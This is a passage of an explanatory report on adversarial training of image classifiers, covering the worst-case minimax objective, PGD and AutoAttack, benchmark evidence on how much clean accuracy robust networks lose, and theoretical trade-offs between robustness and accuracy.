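# Adversarial training and the attacker's intent: do worst-case threat models make classifiers needlessly conservative?

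## What does adversarial training assume about the attacker?

Adversarial training is a way of training machine-learning classifiers to resist attackers who tamper with inputs to change the predictions. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, a spam filter separates spam from ordinary mail, and an image classifier labels a photograph "dog" or "truck". During training, an algorithm alters each example to make the classifier's answer as bad as possible, and the classifier then learns from the altered version.

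The need for adversarial training became clear when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely perceptible change to a photograph could make a well-performing neural network misclassify it. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Researchers are still studying them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a photograph of a panda and a near-copy that a network labels as something else.

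Standard adversarial training assumes that the attacker gains equally from every wrong prediction. This report calls such an attacker an "adversary" and uses "attacker" for anyone who alters an input to change a classifier's prediction, whatever the motive. The literature often uses the two terms interchangeably.

### The minimax objective

A neural network turns an input $x$ into a probability for each class by means of a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. Training adjusts these numbers to fit examples whose correct class $y$ is already known. Ideally it would minimise the number of errors directly. The trouble is that an error count has no slope: an answer is either right or wrong, and a tiny change in the parameters usually makes no difference to the count. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in that grows as the answer gets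 worse. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class means a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of 2.30. With $L$ for the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data, the ordinary objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

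Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The perturbation set $S$ contains the changes that the attacker may make to an input. For each example, the attacker picks the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the defender picks the parameters that minimize the average of these raised losses. The game is zero-sum because both players' objectives depend only on this average, so whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) calls the zero-sum formulation ubiquitous, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the description.

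For images, the perturbation set is usually a norm ball, which contains every change whose size is at most a limit $\epsilon$, called the budget. Size is usually measured by the maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$), the largest amount by which a change moves any single value. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues allowed each value to move by up to 8, and 8/255, about 3% of the range, is still the usual budget. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, including dogs, cats and trucks. Many other experiments use ImageNet, which has larger photographs and, in the version most researchers use, a thousand classes.

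Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search in small steps. Take one CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog. The algorithm moves it to a random point within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and it moves every value by 2 in the harmful direction. If a value has strayed more than 8 from the original photograph, the algorithm pulls it back to the limit, which is the "projection". In symbols, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the pulling back, each step is

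$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The network's parameters stay fixed during the seven steps that alter the dog picture. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss at the altered picture, this time with respect to the parameters, and adjusts them to lower that loss, with the label still "dog". It uses the updated network to compute new alterations for the next batch of photographs.

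*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), uses Danskin's theorem to explain why it helps to adjust the parameters at the altered picture. By this theorem, the slope of a maximum equals the slope of the function at the point that attains it. The theorem does not strictly cover neural networks, so the case for the procedure rests on experiment. The procedure also depends on a thorough search for the maximum. In the 2017 experiments, networks trained on alterations from a single large step had no resistance to PGD.

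The result is measured by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right, and adversarial accuracy, the share that it still gets right when an adversary alters the inputs.

Adversarial training is meant to guard against an attacker who causes errors, but the algorithm simulates one who maximises a surrogate loss. Raising that loss need not cause an error. Robey and colleagues give an example, which can be illustrated with 100 classes. Suppose one alteration leaves the network almost undecided, with 0.011 on the correct class, 0.009 on another and 0.010 on each of the rest. The loss is high (4.51), but the answer is still right. Another alteration puts 0.49 on the correct class and 0.51 on a wrong one, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy picks the first alteration, which is harmless. Robey and colleagues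 therefore give attacker and defender different formulas to optimise, hence the "non-zero-sum" of their title. This changes how the attacker finds errors, but the goal is still an error of any sort.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier has three features with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and a positive score means class A. The input $x = (0.3, 0.1, 0.4)$ belongs to class A. Its score is $0.6 - 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7$, so the prediction is correct.

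An attacker may now change each feature by at most 0.1, which is the attack's budget. The attacker does the most damage by lowering the features with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight, which gives $(0.2, 0.2, 0.3)$ and a score of 0.35. The score drops by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.35$, and the prediction does not change. With a budget of 0.25, the score drops by $0.25 \times 3.5 = 0.875$ to $-0.175$, and the prediction flips.

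*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks, like linear classifiers, go wrong essentially because small changes to many features add up. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and changing each by up to 8/255 can move a linear classifier's score by about 96 times the average absolute weight, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

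The example also shows roughly what adversarial training does to a classifier. With weights $(2, 0, 0)$, the same input has a lower score of 0.6, but an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can reduce it by only 0.5, so the prediction holds. For logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training against the worst allowed change amounts to subtracting the budget times the sum of the absolute weights from the score in favour of the correct class. Training therefore favours weights that add more to this score than an attacker can remove through them. However, the new classifier ignores the second and third features, including any information they carry about unaltered inputs.

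### What the attacker can do and what the attacker wants

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats these as separate dimensions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Standard adversarial training makes strong assumptions about all three. PGD uses the network's own gradients, so the imagined attacker knows the network completely. But "worst case" mostly refers to two other assumptions, and its critics do not always say which they mean.

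Adversarial training assumes that the attacker can make every change in the perturbation set, including combinations of pixel values that nobody could produce with a sticker on a road sign. It also assumes that any error satisfies the attacker. A defender can change either assumption without changing the other. For example, the defender can keep the 8/255 ball but assume that the attacker only wants stop signs to be classified as speed limit signs, or can also allow rotations and shifts of the image while still assuming that any mistake will do.

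The technical vocabulary for desire is the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks. A targeted attack succeeds only if the prediction becomes one of certain chosen classes, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. In their simplest, one-step form, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets them side by side:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

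$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)) \quad \text{(targeted at class } t\text{)}$$

An untargeted attacker raises the loss on the true class $y$, while a targeted attacker lowers the loss on a chosen class $t$. Any wrong class is acceptable to the untargeted attacker, so it has nine possible targets when there are ten classes and 999 when there are a thousand. The attack that Robey and colleagues propose runs a separate search towards every wrong class and keeps the most successful result. A defence against an untargeted attacker has to withstand all of those searches.

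We can write an attacker's goals as a utility matrix, with a row for each true class, a column for each predicted class, and the attacker's gain in each cell. Adversarial training assumes a matrix with 0 on the diagonal, where the prediction is right, and 1 everywhere else. This is a strong assumption, because it means the attacker gains equally from every error. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) point out in *Adversaries with Incentives* that someone who wants to disrupt traffic gains more from making a classifier read "stop" as "yield" than from making it read "no left turn" as "right turn only".

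Adversarial accuracy counts every error equally, so maximising errors is different from maximising harm, although both are called the worst case. Suppose that under attack one network misreads 10 road signs in 100, every time as a sign with nearly the same meaning, and another misreads only 5, every time a stop sign as a yield sign. The second has the better adversarial accuracy (95% against 90%), but a city should install the first because its errors are less dangerous. Even an attacker who wants to cause as much harm as possible prefers some errors to others, and the error count does not reflect that preference.

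Assuming an adversary is still useful to a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's motives, because it gives a lower bound on accuracy. For a fixed classifier and perturbation set, the adversary finds an error wherever an allowed change produces one, so no attacker with other aims can push accuracy lower. In practice the bound is approximate, since PGD can miss errors. Mądry and colleagues valued this guarantee because if the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack succeeds, whoever makes it. Motives would stop mattering if no errors were left, but their CIFAR-10 network classified only 45.8% of test images correctly against a 20-step attack. With that many errors left, it matters which ones the training works to prevent.

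### From spam filters to photographs

The first researchers on the subject gave their attackers aims. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own gains and costs. The paper's term for the spammer is "adversary", but in the terms used here he is an attacker with a rather narrow goal. He gains when his spam passes as innocent mail, loses when the filter catches it, and has no interest in what happens to other people's mail, which he cannot alter. Each change to an e-mail also costs him something, so he looks for the least costly set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the difference between getting through and getting caught. If getting through is worth 5 to him and getting caught costs 1, that difference is 6. If each altered word costs 1, he will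 alter four words to get past the filter, but he will leave a message unchanged if it would need eight.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and let the spammer probe the filter with test messages, but they kept the costs of changing a message. Their attacker starts from the e-mail that makes the best sales pitch and looks for the lowest-cost changes that will get it past the filter. Deleting the name of the product has a higher cost than deleting most other words because it hurts sales more. The cost of a message is the sum of its changes, each multiplied by a weight for that feature.

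These costs determine which features the attacker changes. Lowd and Meek showed that against a linear filter with continuous features, the attacker needs to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. In the example above, with equal costs, he would lower the first feature by 0.35 and leave the other two alone, which brings the score from 0.7 to zero. If changing the first feature cost ten times as much as changing either of the others, he would raise the second by 0.7 instead. An attacker under the maximum norm would bring the score to zero by moving all three features by 0.2, because that norm measures only the largest change, and moving the other features by the same amount doesn't increase it.

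When researchers turned to images, they mostly stopped modeling the attacker's aims and costs, even though the work on images began with a targeted attack. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen label. In their best-known illustration, the network labels every altered picture an ostrich, but they don't describe an attacker who would want that. Ehrenberg and colleagues remark that researchers typically use targeted attacks this way, to show that a network is vulnerable to any target.

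Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the budget and raised the loss, which made attacks fast enough to use during training. They wanted small changes because a sensible classifier should not respond to differences below the precision of its inputs, a reason that had little to do with attackers. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. They also hoped that training on altered examples would improve ordinary performance, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it reduced the error rate on unaltered test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. At this stage the norm ball was largely a test of whether the network had learned the right thing. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues presented it as a security guarantee.

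In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik (2023) concludes that the choice of norm in both traditions came more from research convention than from any principled analysis of threats. He acknowledges that maximising error is a proxy for what attackers want, but defends it as one that has helped the field make progress. He adds that the training loop works the same way however the altered inputs are produced, so a defender could replace the standard adversary, PGD, with a model of how human attackers behave and leave everything else in place.

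### The claim in three premises

Ehrenberg and colleagues think that defenders should change it. In their view, preparing for an opponent who wants any error at all leads to "unnecessarily conservative training", and they propose strategic training, which defends only against attackers whose goals the defender considers possible. The complaint is that standard adversarial training is needlessly conservative, in the sense that it gives up accuracy to resist attacks that no plausible attacker would make. It rests on three premises:

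1. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.
2. Part of that loss comes from resisting attacks that nobody wants to make.
3. A defender can recover that part at an acceptable risk.

Premise 1 is the least controversial, at least for photographs. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy was 87.3% after adversarial training, against 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. But premise 1 does not imply premise 2, because the loss might have other causes. In the linear example, the robust classifier ignores two of its three features because of what the attacker can do. The attacker's goals make no difference there, since with two classes there is only one wrong answer to aim for. (They would matter if attackers only altered inputs from one of the two classes, as spammers do.) Network size is another possible cause. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks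 against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every input, which larger networks did not do. To establish premise 2, one has to hold the perturbation set and the network fixed, change only the attacker's goals, and see whether accuracy recovers.

Premise 3 relies on the defender knowing what the attacker wants. Suppose a defender trains a road-sign classifier to resist attackers who want stop signs classified as yield signs, but the actual attacker is satisfied with any misclassification. This mismatch between the attacker assumed in training and the one met in use is called misspecification, and the classifier may then do worse than one trained against a worst-case attacker. Whether the accuracy regained by assuming a narrower attacker justifies that risk depends on how often misspecification happens and how much worse the classifier does when it happens.

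## How much ordinary accuracy does adversarial training cost?

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost about eight percentage points of clean accuracy in 2017, but one early network is weak evidence of the method's general effect. Researchers have since published hundreds of adversarially trained networks. Their papers usually report clean and adversarial accuracy, but rarely mention the accuracy of a comparable network after ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up this comparison figure for 186 networks and found an average shortfall of 3.5 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the images, the perturbation set and the choice of ordinary network.

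### How RobustBench measures adversarial accuracy

All 186 networks come from a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues presented in *RobustBench* (2020). They set it up because published figures for adversarial accuracy were often too high. A weak attack misses errors and makes a network look more robust than it is, so any measured figure is an upper bound on the true accuracy.

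The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that withstood the earlier ones:

1. A version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls.
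2. The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero, which leaves the first attack with no direction to follow. The second loss is a ratio of differences between class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it.
3. A search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
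4. A search that ignores gradients and tries out up to 5,000 changes per image, using only the network's outputs.

AutoAttack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, so it simulates the same adversary that standard adversarial training assumes. Its targeted attacks try nine target classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases the adversarial accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 networks it was lower by more than ten points. Adversarial training held up better than most defences. An early edition of RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.0% adversarial accuracy, 1.8 points below the 45.8% they had measured with 20 steps of PGD.

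RobustBench excludes classifiers that have no usable gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each prediction, because these features can defeat the standard attacks without making the classifier more robust. Even with these exclusions, AutoAttack sometimes overestimates a network's robustness. One CIFAR-10 entry, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks the entry second. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figure, so still counts it as the most robust network on that track.

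### The gap in four tracks

VanillaBench covers four RobustBench tracks, each of which pairs a dataset with a perturbation set. Three tracks use the maximum norm. The fourth limits the Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$), the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Two tracks use CIFAR-10, one uses ImageNet, and one uses CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes.

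For each adversarially trained network, Bunzel takes the clean accuracy and subtracts that of an ordinary reference. Four references come from Papers with Code, a public ranking of published results: the best ordinary network, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best one up to the year the robust network appeared. Another reference is an ordinary network with the same architecture (arrangement of layers), or a similar one if nobody has published a figure for the exact match. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

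| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean adversarial accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) |
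| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) |

These averages include many old or experimental networks. One CIFAR-10 entry has a clean accuracy of only 44.7%, almost 55 points below the best ordinary network. A defender choosing a classifier today would look at the top of the leaderboard, where the gaps are smaller. The ten most robust networks in each track trail the best ordinary network by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean norm, 5.9 with the maximum norm, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. MixedNUTS and a close relative, which each combine a robust network with an ordinary one, have the smallest gap on the main CIFAR-10 track, about 4.3 points.

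### Why the reference matters

The current leader on the main CIFAR-10 track is a very large network from 2024, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an adversarial accuracy of 73.71%. It is a WideResNet-94-16, part of a common family of image classifiers whose names give their depth and width. Its clean accuracy is 5.8 points below that of the best ordinary network in VanillaBench, which reaches 99.5%. But it is only 1.1 points below that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which has a clean accuracy of 94.78% in the model tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the benchmark.

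These two comparisons measure different things. A company that would otherwise install the best classifier on the market gives up 5.8 points of accuracy by installing the robust one. But part of that difference comes from architecture and training data, and the company would lose it with any WideResNet, robust or not. Measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself requires comparing the robust network with an ordinary one that is identical in every other respect.

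VanillaBench only approximates this. Of the 184 networks with an architecture match, 94 are matched to a proxy, meaning a related architecture rather than the same one. The published accuracies also come from different training recipes. Bunzel takes 96.0% as the ordinary accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench lists 94.78% for the same architecture. This 1.2-point difference is larger than the 1.1-point gap in the previous paragraph, so small gaps are unreliable. Bunzel recommends training ordinary and robust versions under one protocol, which would remove the problem.

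The networks also differ in training data. The leading CIFAR-10 network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, and Croce and colleagues note that extra data gives a clear advantage in both clean and adversarial accuracy. An ordinary network trained on the same images might also do better than the published reference, in which case the matched comparison understates the loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

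The matched gap on CIFAR-100 is probably too large. Bunzel places the top network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%. VanillaBench lists exactly that accuracy for the same proxy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it would be close to the best ordinary network's 96.08% and far above the 80.75% that VanillaBench lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. Most likely, a CIFAR-10 figure was used in the CIFAR-100 comparison. The top network's gap to the WideResNet-28-10 would be less than six points, though the WideResNet-28-10 is a much smaller network. The mean gap of 14.0 points for exact matches is safer to use because it avoids the doubtful proxy, though it is based on only ten networks.

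The Papers with Code references have flaws too. Bunzel acknowledges that Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models and data, has trimmed the rankings. They list 93.57% as the best ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy up to 2018, although Mądry and colleagues had reported 95.2% for an ordinary network a year earlier. Year-by-year comparisons from that period therefore understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

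### Why the tracks differ

The two CIFAR-10 tracks use the same photographs but different perturbation sets, and the mean gap to a matched architecture is 7.6 points in one and 3.5 in the other. Bunzel attributes the smaller gap to the weaker attack. A Euclidean budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, moves each value by only about 2.3 steps out of 255, against 8 steps under the maximum norm. (An attacker can also concentrate the Euclidean budget on a few values and move those much further, so neither perturbation set contains the other.)

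The tracks contain different networks, which could explain part of the difference. But some research groups trained the same architecture for both. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2023 has a clean accuracy of 93.25% in its maximum-norm version and 95.54% in its Euclidean version. For a ResNet-50, a smaller and older design, the figures are 87.03% and 90.83%. This is fairly good evidence that the loss of accuracy depends on what the defender assumes the attacker can do. It doesn't show whether the attacker's goals matter, because those are the same in both tracks.

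The tracks can't show how much the number of possible errors affects the loss of accuracy, because they differ in other ways too. CIFAR-100 has the same perturbation budget as the main CIFAR-10 track, but an untargeted attacker can aim for 99 wrong classes instead of nine. Critics of the worst-case assumption might expect adversarial training to reduce accuracy more for that reason, since many of the 99 errors would be of no use to anyone. But CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, and its classes resemble each other more, so ordinary networks are less accurate on it too. ImageNet has a thousand classes and a smaller accuracy gap than CIFAR-100, but it also has half the perturbation budget and far more data.

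The ranking also depends on measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points. In the exact matches on the main CIFAR-10 track, a typical ordinary network misclassifies 4% of unaltered images and a typical robust one about 12%, three times as many. On CIFAR-100 the error rate rises by more points, from about 22% to 36%, but by a smaller proportion.

### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has tried to raise clean and adversarial accuracy together while keeping the standard adversary. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) compared a network's class scores for original and altered images. They found that after adversarial training, the scores moved less for images where the attack succeeded than for those where it failed. Training the network to keep the first group's scores still would therefore not help much, because those images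 were too close to the boundary between classes. Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty that makes the scores change evenly between the original image and the altered one, so that at the halfway point the scores should have moved half the distance.

Wang and Liu added RPAT to four existing forms of adversarial training on three datasets. Under the maximum norm, clean accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations and adversarial accuracy in 10. Adding it to standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.2% and adversarial accuracy from 46.7% to 48.0%. Their best result on CIFAR-10 was 87.6% clean and 55.8% adversarial accuracy, using a WideResNet-34-10 and a technique that pastes parts of training images into each other. The strongest earlier method reached 86.7% and 55.6% under the same conditions.

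Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images so close to a decision boundary that a tenth of the usual budget is enough to change the prediction. When they altered these images less during training, adversarial accuracy hardly changed, while clean accuracy could improve. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker alterations for such images, and adds a penalty that encourages consistent predictions on blends of altered images. These results suggest that standard adversarial training gives up some clean accuracy for no benefit, even when the attacker is satisfied with any error. A defender could therefore recover that accuracy without knowing anything about the attacker's goals.

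Methods such as RAAT have so far recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% adversarial accuracy with RAAT, against 82.9% and 46.7% with standard adversarial training. Bunzel reports 93.0% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, so RAAT recovers less than one of the roughly ten percentage points lost. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy stays at about 60%, about 21 points below Bunzel's figure for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, a version of RAAT built on a stronger earlier method reaches 82.8% clean and 51.7% adversarial accuracy, compared with 82.3% and 50.8% for RPAT.

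Extra data has made a much larger difference than these new penalties. In a 2020 paper, a WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data has a clean accuracy of 85.3% and an adversarial accuracy of 57.1%, while one trained with extra data has 91.1% and 65.9%. In 2023, another group trained a WideResNet-28-10 partly on images generated by a diffusion model and reached 92.4% and 67.3%. Without such images, RAAT reached 87.5% and 51.8% with the same architecture.

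### Is the gap closing?

The gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and ordinary networks narrowed up to 2024. The mean clean accuracy of new CIFAR-10 entries under the maximum norm rose from 84.6% in 2020 to 91.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary network stayed at 99.5%, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to 8. On ImageNet, it shrank from about 25 points in 2019 to 14 in 2024. Robustness also rose, from an adversarial accuracy of 65.9% for the leading CIFAR-10 network of 2020 to 73.7% for the current leader.

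But some of the progress would have happened without better adversarial training. The 2019 ImageNet entry is a ResNet-50, which reaches only 76.5% with ordinary training. The current leaders use newer architectures that also do better on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks have little room left to improve, so almost any progress by robust networks narrows the gap.

Later changes are harder to assess. The most recent network in RobustBench dates from 2024, according to Bunzel. The leading network on CIFAR-100 has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% adversarial accuracy, and the leader on ImageNet has 78.6% and 59.7%. RPAT and RAAT improve on similar methods on small or medium-sized networks, but neither comes near the leaderboard's best figures.

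Bunzel compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium: two points may be acceptable, while ten may make a classifier unusable. Whether the premium is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an adversarial accuracy of zero. If a fraction $p$ of inputs came from an adversary, the leading CIFAR-10 network would make fewer errors overall once

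$$0.9368(1-p) + 0.7371p > 0.9478(1-p),$$

which is true when $p$ exceeds about 1.5%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet the premium is higher. An adversarially trained version from 2020 has a clean accuracy of 64.0% and an adversarial accuracy of 35.0%, against 76.5% and zero for the ordinary version, and the break-even point is about 26%.

This calculation and every adversarial accuracy on the leaderboard assume that any error will satisfy the attacker. The benchmarks establish that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, but they never vary the attacker's goals, so they cannot show how much of that loss comes from resisting attacks that nobody would make.

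## Does the worst-case objective itself cause the loss of accuracy?

Ehrenberg and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got a clean accuracy of 93.1% with ordinary training and 79.8% with adversarial training. They attribute the 13.3-point gap to the attacker's assumed motive, since nobody gains from errors on unaltered images. But ordinary training removes the attacker's abilities (the perturbation set) as well as his motive, so the comparison can't show which is responsible for the gap.

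Other researchers blame the loss of accuracy on the data, too few training examples, overly simple classifiers, the loss function or the size of the perturbation set. If these factors account for most of the lost accuracy, a defender has less to gain from assuming a narrower attacker.

### An example where robustness must cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem in which every robust classifier loses clean accuracy, however much data it is trained on. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

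For $p = 0.7$, $d = 900$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.1$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation $1/30$, so its sign is wrong only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean, toward the wrong label. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

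An attacker who can shift each feature by up to $2\eta = 0.2$ moves every weak feature against the label. This centres their average on $-0.1y$, and the same classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.2 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 70% of the time, with or without the attack.

A shift of $\eta$ is enough to give the weak features a mean of zero for both labels. They then carry no information about the label, so no classifier can be right more than 70% of the time under attack, and the averaging classifier is right only 50% of the time. The second $\eta$ makes the weak features misleading, because they now look exactly like those of the opposite class.

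Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers this stronger attack. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with a maximum-norm budget of at least $2\eta$.

The proof compares the inputs on which the strong feature and the weak features disagree, with and without an attack. Without an attack, they disagree on 30% of inputs, and the weak features are right (ignoring the 0.1% of cases where their average misleads). With the attack, they disagree on 70% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. No classifier can distinguish the two cases, since the inputs look the same. Suppose a classifier follows the strong feature in a fraction $q$ of disagreements. It then misclassifies $0.3q$ of unaltered inputs and classifies $0.7q$ of altered inputs correctly. (Contradicting both kinds of feature when they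 agree gives an even worse trade-off.) So giving up one percentage point of clean accuracy adds at most $7/3$ points of adversarial accuracy. With 99% clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy is at most 2.3%, and 70% adversarial accuracy requires 30% clean error.

The size of the trade-off depends heavily on $p$. In the example Tsipras and colleagues give, $p = 0.95$, and giving up one point of clean accuracy can add up to 19 points of adversarial accuracy. If $p$ were 1, the strong feature alone would predict the label perfectly and there would be no trade-off. The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not, and assumes that the defender knows the distribution exactly, so neither a better network nor more data would help.

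This example, like the linear classifier with three features, has only two classes, so an attacker who wants a particular error behaves the same as one who wants any error, unless the attacker only attacks inputs from one class.

### Do photographs behave like the example?

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, and the threshold rose with the attacker's budget.

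On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell as the maximum-norm budget used in training increased, from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6% with a budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. Mixing unaltered images into each training batch raised the last figure to 84.7% but lowered adversarial accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. A lack of unaltered training images therefore does not fully explain the loss of clean accuracy.

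One objection is that people recognise dogs and trucks accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes, so a classifier must be able to do both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people make more errors than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people disregard. Even if a perfect classifier exists, some of the accuracy of today's networks may come from fragile features, which adversarial training would stop them from using.

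*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes the objection more precise. Two classes are $r$-separated if every input of one is at least $2r$ away from every input of the other. A classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest original image is then both accurate and robust, because an attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its original than to anything in another class. In four image datasets, the separation was well above the usual attack budget, which suggests that the loss of accuracy is not inherent to photographs.

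However, separation in a dataset doesn't guarantee separation among all the inputs a classifier could receive. Samples from the example with 900 weak features would also be well separated. Two inputs with different labels typically differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker's budget is only 0.2. Yet Tsipras and colleagues' theorem shows that no classifier can be both accurate and robust there, because the distributions of the two classes overlap. Measured distances between photographs are therefore fairly weak evidence that the trade-off is avoidable.

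### Too few training examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied a problem where an accurate and robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. Inputs of class $y$ scatter around a centre $y\theta^*$, with equal noise in each of $d$ directions. The centre is at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, and the standard deviation of the noise is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner can then reach a clean error of at most 1% from one labelled example, by using the example multiplied by its label as the weights of a linear classifier.

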